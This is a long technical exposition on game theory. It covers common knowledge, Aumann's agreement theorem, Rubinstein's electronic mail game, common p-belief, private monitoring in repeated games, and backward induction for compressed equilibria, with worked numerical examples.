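Two people can know both answers, and know that they both know them, without disagreeing about anything. The coin toss serves only to keep every row of the worker's view possible, so 3/7 need not be anyone's belief.

If the worker secretly shirks, the agents' actual beliefs also differ, with the worker's at 1/2 and the partner's at 1/3. This is consistent with the theorem because the worker's belief is not common knowledge. The theorem would not apply anyway, since Aumann assumes that every possible combination of the agents' information has positive prior probability, and shirking has probability zero under the prediction.

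### What everyone has to know

The views are common knowledge only if their inputs are. These inputs include the common observations, which must reach everyone in a way that everyone can count on. For example, if a message takes either one or two seconds to arrive and the receiver doesn't know when it was sent, its content may never become common knowledge. The model avoids this problem by giving all agents the observation Z_t in the same numbered period.

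The agents need common knowledge of six other things. The project, with and without the alarm, shows what can go wrong. As before, the partner funds a second period only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.4 to the project being good.

- The initial distribution. Suppose the partner privately starts from 0.7, while the worker thinks that both start from 1/2. After work without success, the partner's belief is 7/13, or about 0.54. The worker thinks it is 1/3 and wrongly expects the funding to stop.
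- The dynamics. Suppose a good project turns bad between the periods with probability 1/4, and only the worker knows this. After work without success, the worker's belief for period 2 is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. If it assumes that the partner has made the same correction, it will attribute 1/4 to a partner who still uses 1/3.
- The observation rules. Suppose the partner thinks that the alarm rings at random. When it rings, the partner stays at 1/3 and stops the funding, but a worker who expects a uniform reset to 1/2 counts on more money.
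- The summary functions. Suppose the partner thinks that the worker remembers k, but the worker remembers only what it did last. The partner's table then has no row for the information on which the worker acts.
- The predicted strategies. Suppose the partner expects work, but the worker thinks that the partner expects shirking. After no success, the worker puts the partner's belief at 1/2 when it is 1/3.
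- The update rule. Bayes' rule follows from the other items, but the resets are a separate convention. In the earlier example with the alarm, a worker who expects a uniform reset shirks, and gets nothing if the partner in fact uses the pessimistic one.

Using the same rule does not help agents who don't know they share it. A worker who wrongly thinks the partner uses a different reset will make the same mistakes as one whose partner really does.

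The list leaves out utilities because the agents can compute views for any prediction, even one that isn't sensible. But they need to know one another's utilities to work out which predictions are equilibria.

When something on the list is not common knowledge, modellers can often use a method that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. They treat the unknown quantity as part of the state and let some agents have private information about it. For example, if the partner might start from 1/2 or from 0.7, its starting point becomes part of its private summary. The tables double in size, and the agents now need common knowledge of how likely each starting point is.

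Harsanyi also argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He did not find this conclusive, since each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

### Where a shared prediction could come from

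The strongest requirement on the list is common knowledge of the predicted strategies. Tavafoghi and colleagues take the idea of a shared prediction from Nash and also assume that the agents' rationality is common knowledge. Each agent's predicted strategy must then be optimal against the others', because otherwise everyone could foresee that the agent would depart from it. A shared prediction therefore has to be an equilibrium, though this doesn't explain why the agents would share one.

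Players can sometimes deduce what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help with the harvest. The farmer with the later crop reasons that her neighbour will have nothing to gain from helping her once his own corn is in, so he won't return the favour. So she doesn't help him, and he doesn't help her. She only needs to know what he wants and that he is rational, but longer games require more levels of knowledge about each other's rationality.

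When a game has several equilibria, the agents also can't deduce which one to play. Tavafoghi and colleagues give an example in which two agents play the same game twice. Each time, the game has two pure-strategy equilibria. The first gives 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, and the second gives them 2 and 10. If agent 1 plays its part in the first while agent 2 plays its part in the second, both get 0.

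The agents could agree on an equilibrium by talking beforehand. The agreement would need no enforcement, because no agent gains by breaking it alone. But Tavafoghi and colleagues doubt that agents in a complicated and changing environment would reach elaborate agreements. They use this doubt to argue for compressed strategies, which are simpler than schemes of reward and punishment. The same doubt applies somewhat to compressed strategies, because the agents still have to agree on one compressed equilibrium and its resets.

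Shared background can replace an agreement. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a couple who lose each other in a department store both go to the coffee bar, because each knows that the other loves cappuccino and would expect to meet there. It is harder to see how shared background could settle the exact probabilities with which two rival firms randomize their choices.

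Experience might do better, because a partner who has paid for many similar projects would see about a quarter of them succeed in the first period if the workers work, and none if they shirk. The partner can check the prediction on average this way without seeing any worker's action. But the partner gets no evidence about what happens after an alarm, because the alarm never rings as long as everybody works. We saw that the reset after an alarm can determine whether working is an equilibrium.

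Agents also have to keep using the prediction after seeing something it ruled out. Tavafoghi and colleagues assume that an agent then revises its opinion of what the others did but keeps its prediction of what they will do next. However, an agent who has found one part of a prediction false might reasonably doubt the rest.

### The electronic mail game

Full common knowledge is hard to get, and many levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" can fail to substitute for it. The best-known example is in *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989). *Supplement to Common Knowledge* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari 2022) works through a version with two players, Lizzi and Joanna.

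There are two states, and each player chooses A or B. In state 1, the players do best if both choose A. In state 2, they earn 2 each if both choose B. A player who chooses B alone loses 4 in either state, and choosing A in state 2 always gives 0.

Only Lizzi learns the state. In state 2, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Each computer then confirms every message it receives, until one fails to arrive. Each message fails with a small probability r. Afterward, each player sees how many messages her own computer sent. If r = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average, so both players usually know that the state is 2, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels.

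Suppose Lizzi chooses A in state 1, and the states were about equally likely at the start. If Joanna receives nothing, she concludes that the state is almost certainly 1 and also chooses A. Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message failed, which has probability r, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − r)r. The probability that her own message failed is therefore

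r / (r + (1 − r)r) = 1/(2 − r),

which is slightly more than one half. In that case Joanna chooses A. Lizzi can then expect at most about 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 4 = −1 from B, so she chooses A, which gives her 0.

Joanna can predict this. If her computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more, she thinks it more likely than not that the confirmation failed, in which case Lizzi chooses A. She therefore chooses A as well. The same reasoning applies after any larger number of messages. The players never choose B, although they could both earn 2 by choosing it if state 2 were common knowledge.

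Two depots that tried to switch from one shared prediction to another by e-mail could have the same problem, if a depot that switched alone would lose enough. But the argument itself depends on many levels of knowledge. After fifty messages, Lizzi chooses A because she relies on Joanna to have reasoned correctly about the previous step, and on Joanna to rely on her for the step before that, and so on back to the first message. If the players have some doubt about each other's rationality, this reasoning can fail, and they may choose B.

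### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, approximate common knowledge in a different way, by replacing knowledge with belief of probability at least p. An event F is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, every agent assigns it probability at least p. An event E is common p-belief in a state if that state belongs to some p-evident event F, and every agent assigns E probability at least p whenever F occurs.

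In the electronic mail game, state 2 is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more. Any candidate for F contains an outcome with the fewest messages. If no messages were sent in that outcome, the state is 1 and Lizzi knows it. Otherwise, one player cannot distinguish it from the outcome with one message fewer, which she finds more likely. That outcome lies outside F, so she gives F a probability below one half.

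Now switch off the confirmations, so that Lizzi's computer sends a single message in state 2, which arrives with probability 0.99. Let F be the event that the state is 2 and the message arrived. When F occurs, Joanna is certain of it and Lizzi gives it a probability of 0.99, so state 2 is common 0.99-belief. If Joanna chooses B when she receives the message, Lizzi expects

0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94

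from B, and 0 from A. Both players are therefore willing to choose B, and in state 2 they succeed 99 times out of 100. One unconfirmed message works better here than a long exchange of confirmations, even though it gives the players fewer levels of knowledge. Lizzi doesn't need certainty, since B is worth choosing whenever she is at least two-thirds sure that Joanna will choose it.

Aumann's theorem also holds approximately when common knowledge is weakened to common p-belief. Monderer and Samet show that if the players' posteriors for an event are common p-belief, any two of them differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.02 for p = 0.99.

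*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves another approximate version of the agreement theorem, using a different measure of closeness. In its definition, A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if each agent can observe some event that differs from B by at most a fraction δ of B's probability, and A fails on at most a fraction ε of B. If the agents' posteriors are nearly common knowledge in this sense, they must be close together.

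This measure cannot show whether the agents will coordinate. In the electronic mail game, let events A and B both be the event that the state is 2. Lizzi observes this event exactly. Joanna observes whether she received a message, which differs from the event only if the first message failed, so δ = 0.01 and ε = 0. These values are the same with and without the confirmations, but the players can coordinate on action B only when there are no confirmations.

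How sure the agents must be of a shared prediction depends on how much they would lose by following it if it were wrong. In the alarm example, working is worth 0.5 to the worker. If the worker thinks the partner will use the pessimistic reset with probability p and the uniform one otherwise, shirking is worth 1 − p, so the worker is willing to work as long as p is at least one half. In the version with two bonuses, a worker who gets the minimum first bonus of 6 expects 0.5 whether it works in both periods or shirks first, so any doubt that the partner will pay that bonus makes shirking more attractive.

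## When the agents observe nothing in common

Suppose the two dispatchers lose the traffic map. Each still hears from its own drivers, but no observation reaches both of them, so C_t stays empty for the whole game. Although the views were meant to condense C_t, Ouyang and colleagues show that the agents can still compute every view in every period from their common knowledge of the model and the predicted strategies alone.

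### Views on a fixed path

Without a common observation, z drops out of F^i, and the update of agent i's view reduces to

π^i_{t+1}(x′, s′) = F^i(x′, s′)

The values of F^i already sum to one because they cover everything that could happen next. Bayes' rule therefore needs no rescaling and its denominator is never zero, so no view ever resets. The next views depend only on the current views and the predicted strategies, so the agents can compute the whole sequence before play begins, and nothing that happens during play changes it.

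Take the project with one worker again, but suppose that only the partner can see whether there is a success. Both still expect the worker to work. These are the views at the start of period 2:

| Project, action and what the partner saw | Worker's view | Partner's view |
|---|---|---|
| Good, worked, success | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Good, worked, no success | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Bad, worked, no success | 1/4 | 1/2 |
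| Good, shirked, no success | 1/4 | 0 |
| Bad, shirked, no success | 1/4 | 0 |

A partner who saw no success believes that the project is good with probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3, as before. A worker who worked has learned nothing about the project, so its belief stays at 1/2, and it gives probability (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4) = 1/4 to the partner having seen a success. A single pair of tables now covers both success and failure, whereas the agents needed a separate pair for each when both could see the outcome. Each agent uses its private information to find the rows that apply.

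These tables are common knowledge although C_t is empty, because they are the same in every possible course of play. For the same reason, no agent can influence anyone's view. With a traffic map, a depot that sends fewer vans than predicted can change the map, and through it the rival's view. Without the map, the depot can change only what the rival's drivers report. A compressed strategy is also simpler, because the views in each period are fixed in advance and an agent needs only its private summary and the date to choose an action.

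But the agents can no longer coordinate as closely. Suppose the worker and the partner can each commit to expanding the project in period 2. Each gains 2 if both commit after a success, and an agent who commits in any other case loses 1. If both see the outcome, they can both commit after a success, which gives each an expected gain of 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. If only the partner sees it, the worker can expect at most 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.25 from committing. The worker therefore doesn't commit, so neither does the partner. The agents can compute their beliefs equally well in both versions, but they can both act on a success only if both see the outcome.

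Ouyang and colleagues add that the equilibria they find without common observations are also perfect Bayesian equilibria, since Bayes' rule always determines the views. They overlook private observations that reveal a deviation, such as the alarm that only the partner hears, for which Bayes' rule still gives 0/0. The claim holds if every summary an agent could ever hold has positive probability in that agent's own view.

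### Witsenhausen's standard form

The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen described a distribution of this kind for teams in 1973, in *A Standard Form for Sequential Stochastic Control*. "Sequential" means that the order in which the agents act is fixed in advance. Yüksel (2018), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, explains the way of modelling that Witsenhausen used for such teams. Every action belongs to a separate decision maker who acts only once, so an agent who acts in ten periods counts as ten decision makers. Decision maker t observes y_t, which depends on chance and on earlier actions, and follows a rule called a design:

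u_t = γ_t(y_t)

Let ω stand for everything that chance decides, and let the history h_t consist of ω and the actions u_1, ..., u_{t−1}. The team starts with a known distribution μ_1 over ω. Once it has chosen γ_t, each history leads to exactly one action, so the next distribution follows without any further randomness:

μ_{t+1}(h_t, u_t) = μ_t(h_t) if u_t = γ_t(y_t), and 0 otherwise

The team can therefore treat the distribution as the state of its problem and the design as its decision. If c(h) is the cost of a complete history and there are n decision makers, the dynamic program is

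V_{n+1}(μ) = Σ_h μ(h) · c(h)

V_t(μ) = min over γ_t of V_{t+1}(μ_{t+1}),

where μ_{t+1} is the distribution that γ_t produces from μ.

In this version of the bit-guessing team, the payoffs are the same as before. Agent 2 still has to guess agent 1's bit X, but instead of seeing agent 1's action A, it receives a private copy Y of A that is wrong with probability 0.1. The two agents therefore observe nothing in common.

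| Agent 1's design | X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1 | Best design for agent 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Guess Y | 0.8 |
| Reverse | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Guess 1 − Y | 0.8 |
| Always 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Any | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Any | 0.3 |

The team can fill in the whole table before anyone observes anything. When A was common information, the coordinator could observe it before choosing between two guesses. Here the coordinator must choose among four complete designs for agent 2, and the one it chooses must serve for both values of Y.

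Yüksel points out that the common information approach requires the decision makers to share some information, whereas Witsenhausen's form applies to every sequential team. Even small team problems can still be hard to solve. Witsenhausen's counterexample, which Yüksel mentions, was still unsolved in 2018 after 50 years. When observations and actions are continuous, it isn't obvious that the minimum in each step is well defined, but Yüksel proves that it is for a reformulated version of the program. The finite model used here avoids this difficulty.

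Ouyang and colleagues say their views are similar to Witsenhausen's distributions when all the agents have the same utility. But the game version needs one distribution per agent, and these distributions stay fixed when we test a secret deviation. The game version also tracks private summaries instead of complete histories.

### Private monitoring

Economists have studied agents with no common observations mainly in repeated games, where the same players face the same choices over and over. Under private monitoring, each player sees only a private, noisy signal of what the others did. The leading example in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) is secret price cutting. A firm that has agreed to keep its price high cannot see what its rivals charge. If its sales are low, a rival might have cut its price or demand might be weak, and another firm whose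 sales are good may suspect nothing.

Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of these games to the lack of common information. Even if the agents can compute all the views without it, those views belong to one given prediction, and economists usually want to know all the payoffs that equilibria could produce. With public signals, the players face the same kind of game after every public history as they did at the start, which allows a recursive description of all those payoffs. Private histories can't play the same role because the players don't commonly know them, as Awaya and Krishna (2019) explain in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*.

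One response is to limit how strategies use private information. *Dynamic Games With Hidden Actions and Hidden States* (Cole and Kocherlakota 1998; journal version 2001) studies games in which each player's hidden actions can affect a state that only that player observes, such as the number of periods a worker has worked. The paper gives an algorithm that finds only those sequential equilibria in which players' private information affects their actions solely through this state.

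Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, start from a given strategy profile and test whether it is an equilibrium. They assume finitely many actions and signals, and that every combination of signals can occur after every combination of actions, so no private signal can prove that someone deviated. Each strategy in the profile must also be a finite automaton, a rule whose actions depend only on which of finitely many internal states it is in. A player then needs beliefs only about the others' current states. These beliefs don't depend on the player's own strategy, so the test can cover deviations that use the full private history.

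There are still infinitely many histories to check. For each internal state, Phelan and Skrzypacz compute the set of beliefs a player in that state might hold. The gain from a deviation is linear in the player's belief, so if the deviation yields no gain at the extreme points of the set, it yields none anywhere in the set.

In one example, two partners each cooperate or defect. A hidden result is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.55 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Each partner independently misperceives the result with probability ε. A partner gains 1 when it sees a good result and loses 0.4 when it cooperates, and each period of delay reduces the value of payoffs by a tenth. Both partners are expected to play a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating after seeing a good result and defecting after seeing a bad one.

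With ε = 0.025, a partner who has just seen a good result assigns a probability of between 0.923 and 0.972 to the other cooperating. After a bad result, the range is 0.036 to 0.189. Cooperating is worthwhile if this probability is at least 0.704, so tit-for-tat passes the test at all four endpoints. With ε = 0.04 it fails, because cooperating is then worthwhile only if the probability is at least about 0.92, and after some histories a partner who has just seen a good result assigns only about 0.88.

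The ranges exist because older results still carry information about the other partner, so the last result alone would not count as sufficient private information. Phelan and Skrzypacz can work with the shorter memory because they check the whole range it allows.

Starting the game with more certainty can stop tit-for-tat from being an equilibrium. With ε still at 0.025 and the cost of cooperating lowered to 0.357, a partner is willing to defect only if it believes that the other will cooperate with probability at most about 0.196. If both know that they start by cooperating, a partner sees a bad result with probability 0.12, and sees a bad result while the other sees a good one with probability 0.975 × 0.025, or about 0.024. After a bad result it therefore believes that the other will cooperate with probability 0.203. This is slightly too high for it to defect as tit-for-tat requires, so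 tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium from this start.

Phelan and Skrzypacz avoid this problem by giving the partners private starting instructions, drawn as if the game had already run for a long time. If both play tit-for-tat, the joint distribution of their next moves follows a fixed path, much like Witsenhausen's, and converges. For ε = 0.025, the limit is about 0.69 for both cooperating, 0.26 for both defecting and 0.02 for each mixed case. (The figures printed by Phelan and Skrzypacz, starting with 0.659, correspond to ε = 0.04.) A partner told to defect is then doubtful enough about the other's cooperation to obey, both at the start and later in the game. Phelan and Skrzypacz prove that if an automaton profile is an equilibrium from at least one starting distribution, it is also an equilibrium from a long-run distribution of this kind.

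Ouyang and colleagues contrast their model with the literature on repeated games. Their model has a changing state and a fixed number of periods, while many of the economic results concern very patient players in games that never end. This difference matters most for folk theorems, which say that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can hold that player to.

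### Announcements as a public history

Players who see nothing in common can still tell one another what they saw. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) studies a model in which the players act in each period, observe their private signals and then simultaneously send public messages. The past messages form a public history. The players don't need this history to compute beliefs, but it lets them all respond to the same information at the same time, and it can reveal a deviation to everyone. But the players choose what to report, so they also need a reason to be honest.

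Kandori and Matsushima prove folk theorems in which the players report voluntarily. According to McLean and colleagues, the theorems require that, for any two players, the private signals of everyone else show statistically whether one of the two has deviated, and which one. Each player's future payoff can then depend only on the others' reports, so the player has no reason to lie. This requires at least three players. It is also somewhat fragile, because an indifferent player has no reason to tell the truth either. McLean and colleagues therefore look for equilibria in which every deviation that matters lowers the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount.

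*Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) reports related results from the same year. One obstacle is that a player may keep quiet about a deviation if the sanction would also hurt that player. With three or more players, a deviation may be detectable without everyone's report, and Compte obtains a folk theorem for payoffs above those of an equilibrium of the one-period game. The result is weaker with two players, but they can almost always get close to an efficient outcome. Compte also finds that players can do better by delaying their reports. Noisy signals sometimes trigger sanctions when nobody has deviated, and saving up reports can reduce this waste.

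Reports can reveal deviations that no player could detect alone. Suppose two inspectors examine the same shipments, half of which are faulty. An inspector who works classifies a shipment correctly with probability 0.95, and one who shirks does so with probability 0.5. Each inspector sees "faulty" half the time whether or not the other works, so neither can detect the other's shirking from its own readings. But if both work and report honestly, their reports agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If one shirks, they agree with probability 0.5, whatever the shirker reports. If one works but reports the opposite of what it saw, they agree with probability 0.095. If disagreement makes future cooperation less likely, patient inspectors have a reason both to work and to tell the truth.

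Kandori and Matsushima's conditions don't cover this case even with more inspectors, because one inspector's shirking doesn't change what the others see. McLean and colleagues apply their conditions to everyone's messages jointly, including the suspects', so they can use disagreements between messages.

Awaya and Krishna build equilibria on this kind of cross-checking. Each player's signal is noisy, but the signals are closely correlated when everyone cooperates and less correlated after a deviation. The players combine their reports into a score, and a low score makes punishment more likely. Awaya and Krishna show that, for any fixed level of patience that is high enough, some games of this type have an equilibrium with messages that yields more total welfare than any equilibrium without them. Their proof bounds the welfare players can achieve without messages. The bound depends on how far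 one player's deviation can shift the distribution of the others' signals, and in the inspectors' case a deviation doesn't shift it at all.

Sugaya (2011) proved that a folk theorem generically holds for very patient players under private monitoring, without communication, when each player has enough possible signals. The advantage of communication that Awaya and Krishna find therefore depends on holding the players' patience fixed. It also depends on how deviations affect the signals. In one of their examples, a deviation makes the signals more closely correlated, so a deviator would look more honest under cross-checking, and communication doesn't help.

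## Finding an equilibrium by working backwards

The agents can compute their views for any prediction, but they still need a prediction that nobody wants to depart from. Tavafoghi and colleagues describe the search for one as circular. What an agent should believe depends on the strategies in earlier periods, and what it should do depends on its beliefs, so in general one has to find the strategies and beliefs for the whole game at once. Ouyang and colleagues confine this circularity to a single period. They work backwards from the last period, as in dynamic programming, and solve each one for every list of views that the agents might hold.

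### Why a best response can be compressed

This works only if an agent needs nothing beyond its private summary and the views, though it is free to use more. For example, a worker on a long project could base today's effort on the exact dates it worked before, even though its summary k records only the number of those dates. Ouyang and colleagues prove that the worker gains nothing by doing so if everyone else uses a compressed strategy.

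From agent i's position, the other agents are then just part of the environment. The environment's hidden state in period t is

(X_t, S_t, π_t),

which consists of the state of the world, all the agents' summaries and all their views. Agent i's action and this hidden state determine the probabilities of everything that comes next:

- The other agents choose their actions from their summaries and the views.
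- The joint action and X_t determine the chances of each new state and each new observation.
- The functions φ turn the old summaries and the latest news into new summaries.
- The update rule ψ turns the old views and the new common observation into new views.

Nothing earlier in the history matters once the hidden state is known. The same is true of agent i's utility once we average it over the actions that the others might take. Agent i therefore faces a POMDP, the single-agent problem from the section on teams, and can act optimally using only its belief about the hidden state.

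Most of the hidden state is not hidden from agent i at all, because it knows its own summary and can compute every view. It is uncertain only about X_t and the other agents' summaries, and it gets its belief about those by conditioning its own view on its own summary. The belief therefore depends only on s^i_t and π_t, which are exactly the inputs of a compressed strategy. The best response comes from the dynamic program

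V^i_t(π_t, s^i_t) = max over a^i of E[ u^i_t(X_t, A_t) + V^i_{t+1}(ψ_{t+1}(π_t, Z_{t+1}), S^i_{t+1}) ],

where agent i takes action a^i and the others follow the prediction. The rule ψ_{t+1} stays the same whichever action agent i considers, because the others would not see a deviation. We solved a small program of this kind for the worker who was offered bonuses of 5 and 6.

We therefore need to test only compressed deviations to check whether a compressed profile is an equilibrium. But if the partner's payments depended on a detail the views leave out, the worker might need that detail too. The theorem also guarantees only that at least one best response is compressed. Others may use more information and do equally well, and an equilibrium sometimes requires one of them.

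### The stage game

Suppose we already know what each agent can expect from period t + 1 onwards, for every list of views and every summary. For each list of views π_t, Ouyang and colleagues define a one-period game. Agent i knows s^i_t, forms its belief from its own view, chooses an action and receives

u^i_t(X_t, A_t) + V^i_{t+1}(ψ_{t+1}(π_t, Z_{t+1}), S^i_{t+1}).

Because the views can differ, the players' beliefs here can come from different prior distributions, rather than from a single one as in a textbook game of incomplete information.

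The second term depends on the strategies we are trying to find. We interpret the next common observation using the rule ψ_{t+1}, which depends on the strategies σ_t that the agents are predicted to follow in period t. So we can't write down the payoffs of the stage game until we have predicted how the agents will play it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore require the equilibrium of the stage game to be the same σ_t that went into the update rule.

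The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Set V^i_{T+1} = 0 for every agent and start with period T.
2. For each list of views, propose strategies σ_t.
3. Use σ_t to compute the next views after each possible common observation, and hence the payoffs of the stage game.
4. Check whether σ_t is an equilibrium of that game. If it isn't, propose something else.
5. Record each agent's expected payoff under σ_t as V^i_t, and move back one period.

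Once the agents have worked backwards to period 1, they can play the game forwards. They start from the initial distribution, look up the strategies for the current views, act, and update the views when the next common observation arrives.

If every step has a solution, the result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In each period, no agent can gain by changing its action, given what it can expect afterwards. Working back through the periods extends this to show that no agent can gain from a compressed deviation, and therefore that none can gain from any deviation.

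In the team's program, each candidate set of prescriptions changed the update as well as the actions. In the game, each agent compares actions with the update held fixed at ψ, and we then check whether the chosen strategies match the ones behind ψ. The team solves a maximisation at each step, but in the game we must find a fixed point, which is a σ_t that is a best response to itself when it also determines how everyone interprets the evidence.

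A maximum over finitely many prescriptions always exists, but a fixed point might not. For any given update rule, the stage game is finite, so it has an equilibrium, perhaps in mixed strategies. Ouyang and colleagues point out that this equilibrium can differ from the strategies that produced the update rule. Tang and colleagues give the same caveat for the backward procedure in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021), and report that equilibria of this kind do not always exist, contrary to an earlier conjecture.

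### Alice and Bob

Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a two-period game. The initial state X_1 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Alice sees it and secretly chooses A, which is also −1 or 1. The state then becomes X_2 = X_1 · A, so choosing 1 preserves it and choosing −1 flips its sign. Alice earns c if she chooses 1. Both players then see a signal that equals X_1 with probability 0.8, and Bob guesses X_2.

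A correct guess by Bob earns Alice 2 if X_2 = 1 and 1 if X_2 = −1, and a wrong guess earns her nothing. Bob's payoffs are the negatives of hers, so the game is zero-sum and he would prefer to guess wrong.

As before, Alice's summary in period 2 is X_2, and Bob has no private information.

Let q be Bob's belief that X_2 = 1. If he guesses 1, he expects to lose 2q, and if he guesses −1, he expects to lose 1 − q. These are equal at q = 1/3, so period 2 has this solution:

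| Bob's belief q | Bob's guess | Alice's payoff if X_2 = 1 | Alice's payoff if X_2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Exactly 1/3 | 1 with any probability b | 2b | 1 − b |
| Above 1/3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Alice's payoffs jump when Bob's belief crosses 1/3. This matters in period 1, because the prediction about Alice determines Bob's belief. Suppose Bob expects Alice to make X_2 = 1 with probability α when X_1 = −1, by flipping, and with probability α′ when X_1 = 1, by keeping. Bayes' rule gives

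q after signal −1 = 0.8α + 0.2α′

q after signal 1 = 0.2α + 0.8α′

Both signals are possible whatever Alice does, so no view ever resets.

Now suppose c = 1.2 and Bob predicts that Alice always keeps the number. Then α = 0 and α′ = 1, and Bob's beliefs are 0.2 and 0.8. He guesses 1 after signal −1 and −1 after signal 1. If X_1 = −1, Alice expects 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 from flipping and 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 from keeping, so she flips. If X_1 = 1, she expects 1.6 from keeping and 0.8 from flipping, so she keeps. In the stage game she therefore always makes X_2 = 1, which is not what Bob predicted.

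We could make this the new prediction. Bob is then certain that X_2 = 1 and always guesses −1. If X_1 = −1, Alice gets 0 from flipping and 2.2 from keeping. If X_1 = 1, she gets 1 from flipping and 1.2 from keeping. So she always keeps the number, which was the first prediction. Each prediction leads to the other, so neither is a fixed point.

The solution is in mixed strategies. Suppose Alice flips with probability 1/6 when X_1 = −1 and always keeps when X_1 = 1. After signal −1, Bob's belief is 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 = 1/3, so he is indifferent, and suppose he guesses 1 with probability 11/12. After signal 1, his belief is 5/6, so he guesses −1. If X_1 = −1, Bob guesses 1 with probability 0.8 × 11/12 = 11/15, and Alice expects about 1.47 whether she flips or keeps. If X_1 = 1, she still prefers to keep, so the prediction agrees with the stage equilibrium.

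Bob's probability of 11/12 shows that the procedure doesn't run entirely backwards. In period 2, Bob is equally happy with any probability when his belief is q = 1/3. The value 11/12 comes from Alice's choice in period 1 and depends on c. When we solve period 2, we therefore have to keep all of Bob's optimal guesses at that belief and choose among them later. Ouyang and colleagues give a strategy in which Bob always guesses 1 there, though they note that any probability would be optimal. With their fixed rule, no equilibrium exists for any c from 0 up to 1.4.

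### Which values of c have a compressed equilibrium

Let b be the probability that Bob guesses 1 after signal −1, and b′ the probability that he guesses 1 after signal 1. Given the true X_1, he guesses 1 with probability

β = 0.8b + 0.2b′ if X_1 = −1

β′ = 0.2b + 0.8b′ if X_1 = 1

Alice's expected payoffs are:

| | Keep (A = 1) | Flip (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| X_1 = −1 | c + 1 − β | 2β |
| X_1 = 1 | c + 2β′ | 1 − β′ |

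So when X_1 = −1, she is willing to make X_2 = 1 if β is at least (1 + c)/3. When X_1 = 1, she is willing to do so if β′ is at least (1 − c)/3.

If Alice always keeps the number, then b = 1 and b′ = 0, so β = 0.8 and β′ = 0.2. The first comparison requires 0.8 ≤ (1 + c)/3, or c ≥ 1.4. The second requires only c ≥ 0.4. So when c ≥ 1.4, there is an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

We can generalise the mixture that worked at c = 1.2 to smaller c. When X_1 = −1, Alice is indifferent if 0.8b = (1 + c)/3, which gives b = (1 + c)/2.4. This is a valid probability if c is at most 1.4. When X_1 = 1, she is willing to keep if 0.2b ≥ (1 − c)/3, which requires c ≥ 0.6.

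Below 0.6, the players need to randomise more:

| Value of c | Chance that Alice flips if X_1 = −1 | Chance that Alice flips if X_1 = 1 | Bob guesses 1 after signal −1 | Bob guesses 1 after signal 1 | Compressed, if Alice's summary is X_2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | 1/6 | 0 | (1 + c)/2.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Between 0 and 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 + 5c/9 | 1/3 − 5c/9 | No |

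Ouyang and colleagues prove existence only for c above 24. They add a fictitious player who chooses Bob's beliefs and whose loss is the squared distance between those beliefs and the ones Bayes' rule gives. In any equilibrium of the enlarged game, the beliefs therefore match Alice's strategy, as the procedure requires. The usual existence theorems need continuous payoffs, so they use a theorem for discontinuous games and check its conditions for large c. But for any c above 2, Alice does better by keeping the number, whatever Bob does, so the equilibrium is obvious without the theorem. The technique might be useful in harder games, but their proof doesn't cover the values of c for which existence is in doubt.

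### Where the short summary fails

At c = 0.3, in the last row of the table, Alice makes X_2 = 1 with probability 1/3, whatever X_1 is. Bob's belief is then 1/3 after both signals. He guesses 1 with probability 1/2 after signal −1 and with probability 1/6 after signal 1. When X_1 = −1, he guesses 1 with probability 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 13/30, and Alice expects 26/30 whether she flips or keeps X_1. When X_1 = 1, he guesses 1 with probability 7/30, and she expects 23/30 either way. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium of the full game.

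Bob has to respond differently to the two signals, even though they leave him with the same belief about X_2, because the payment c tempts Alice to make X_2 equal to X_1. To offset that temptation both when X_1 = −1 and when X_1 = 1, Bob has to guess 1 more often when X_1 was probably −1. He is willing to do this because he is indifferent between his guesses.

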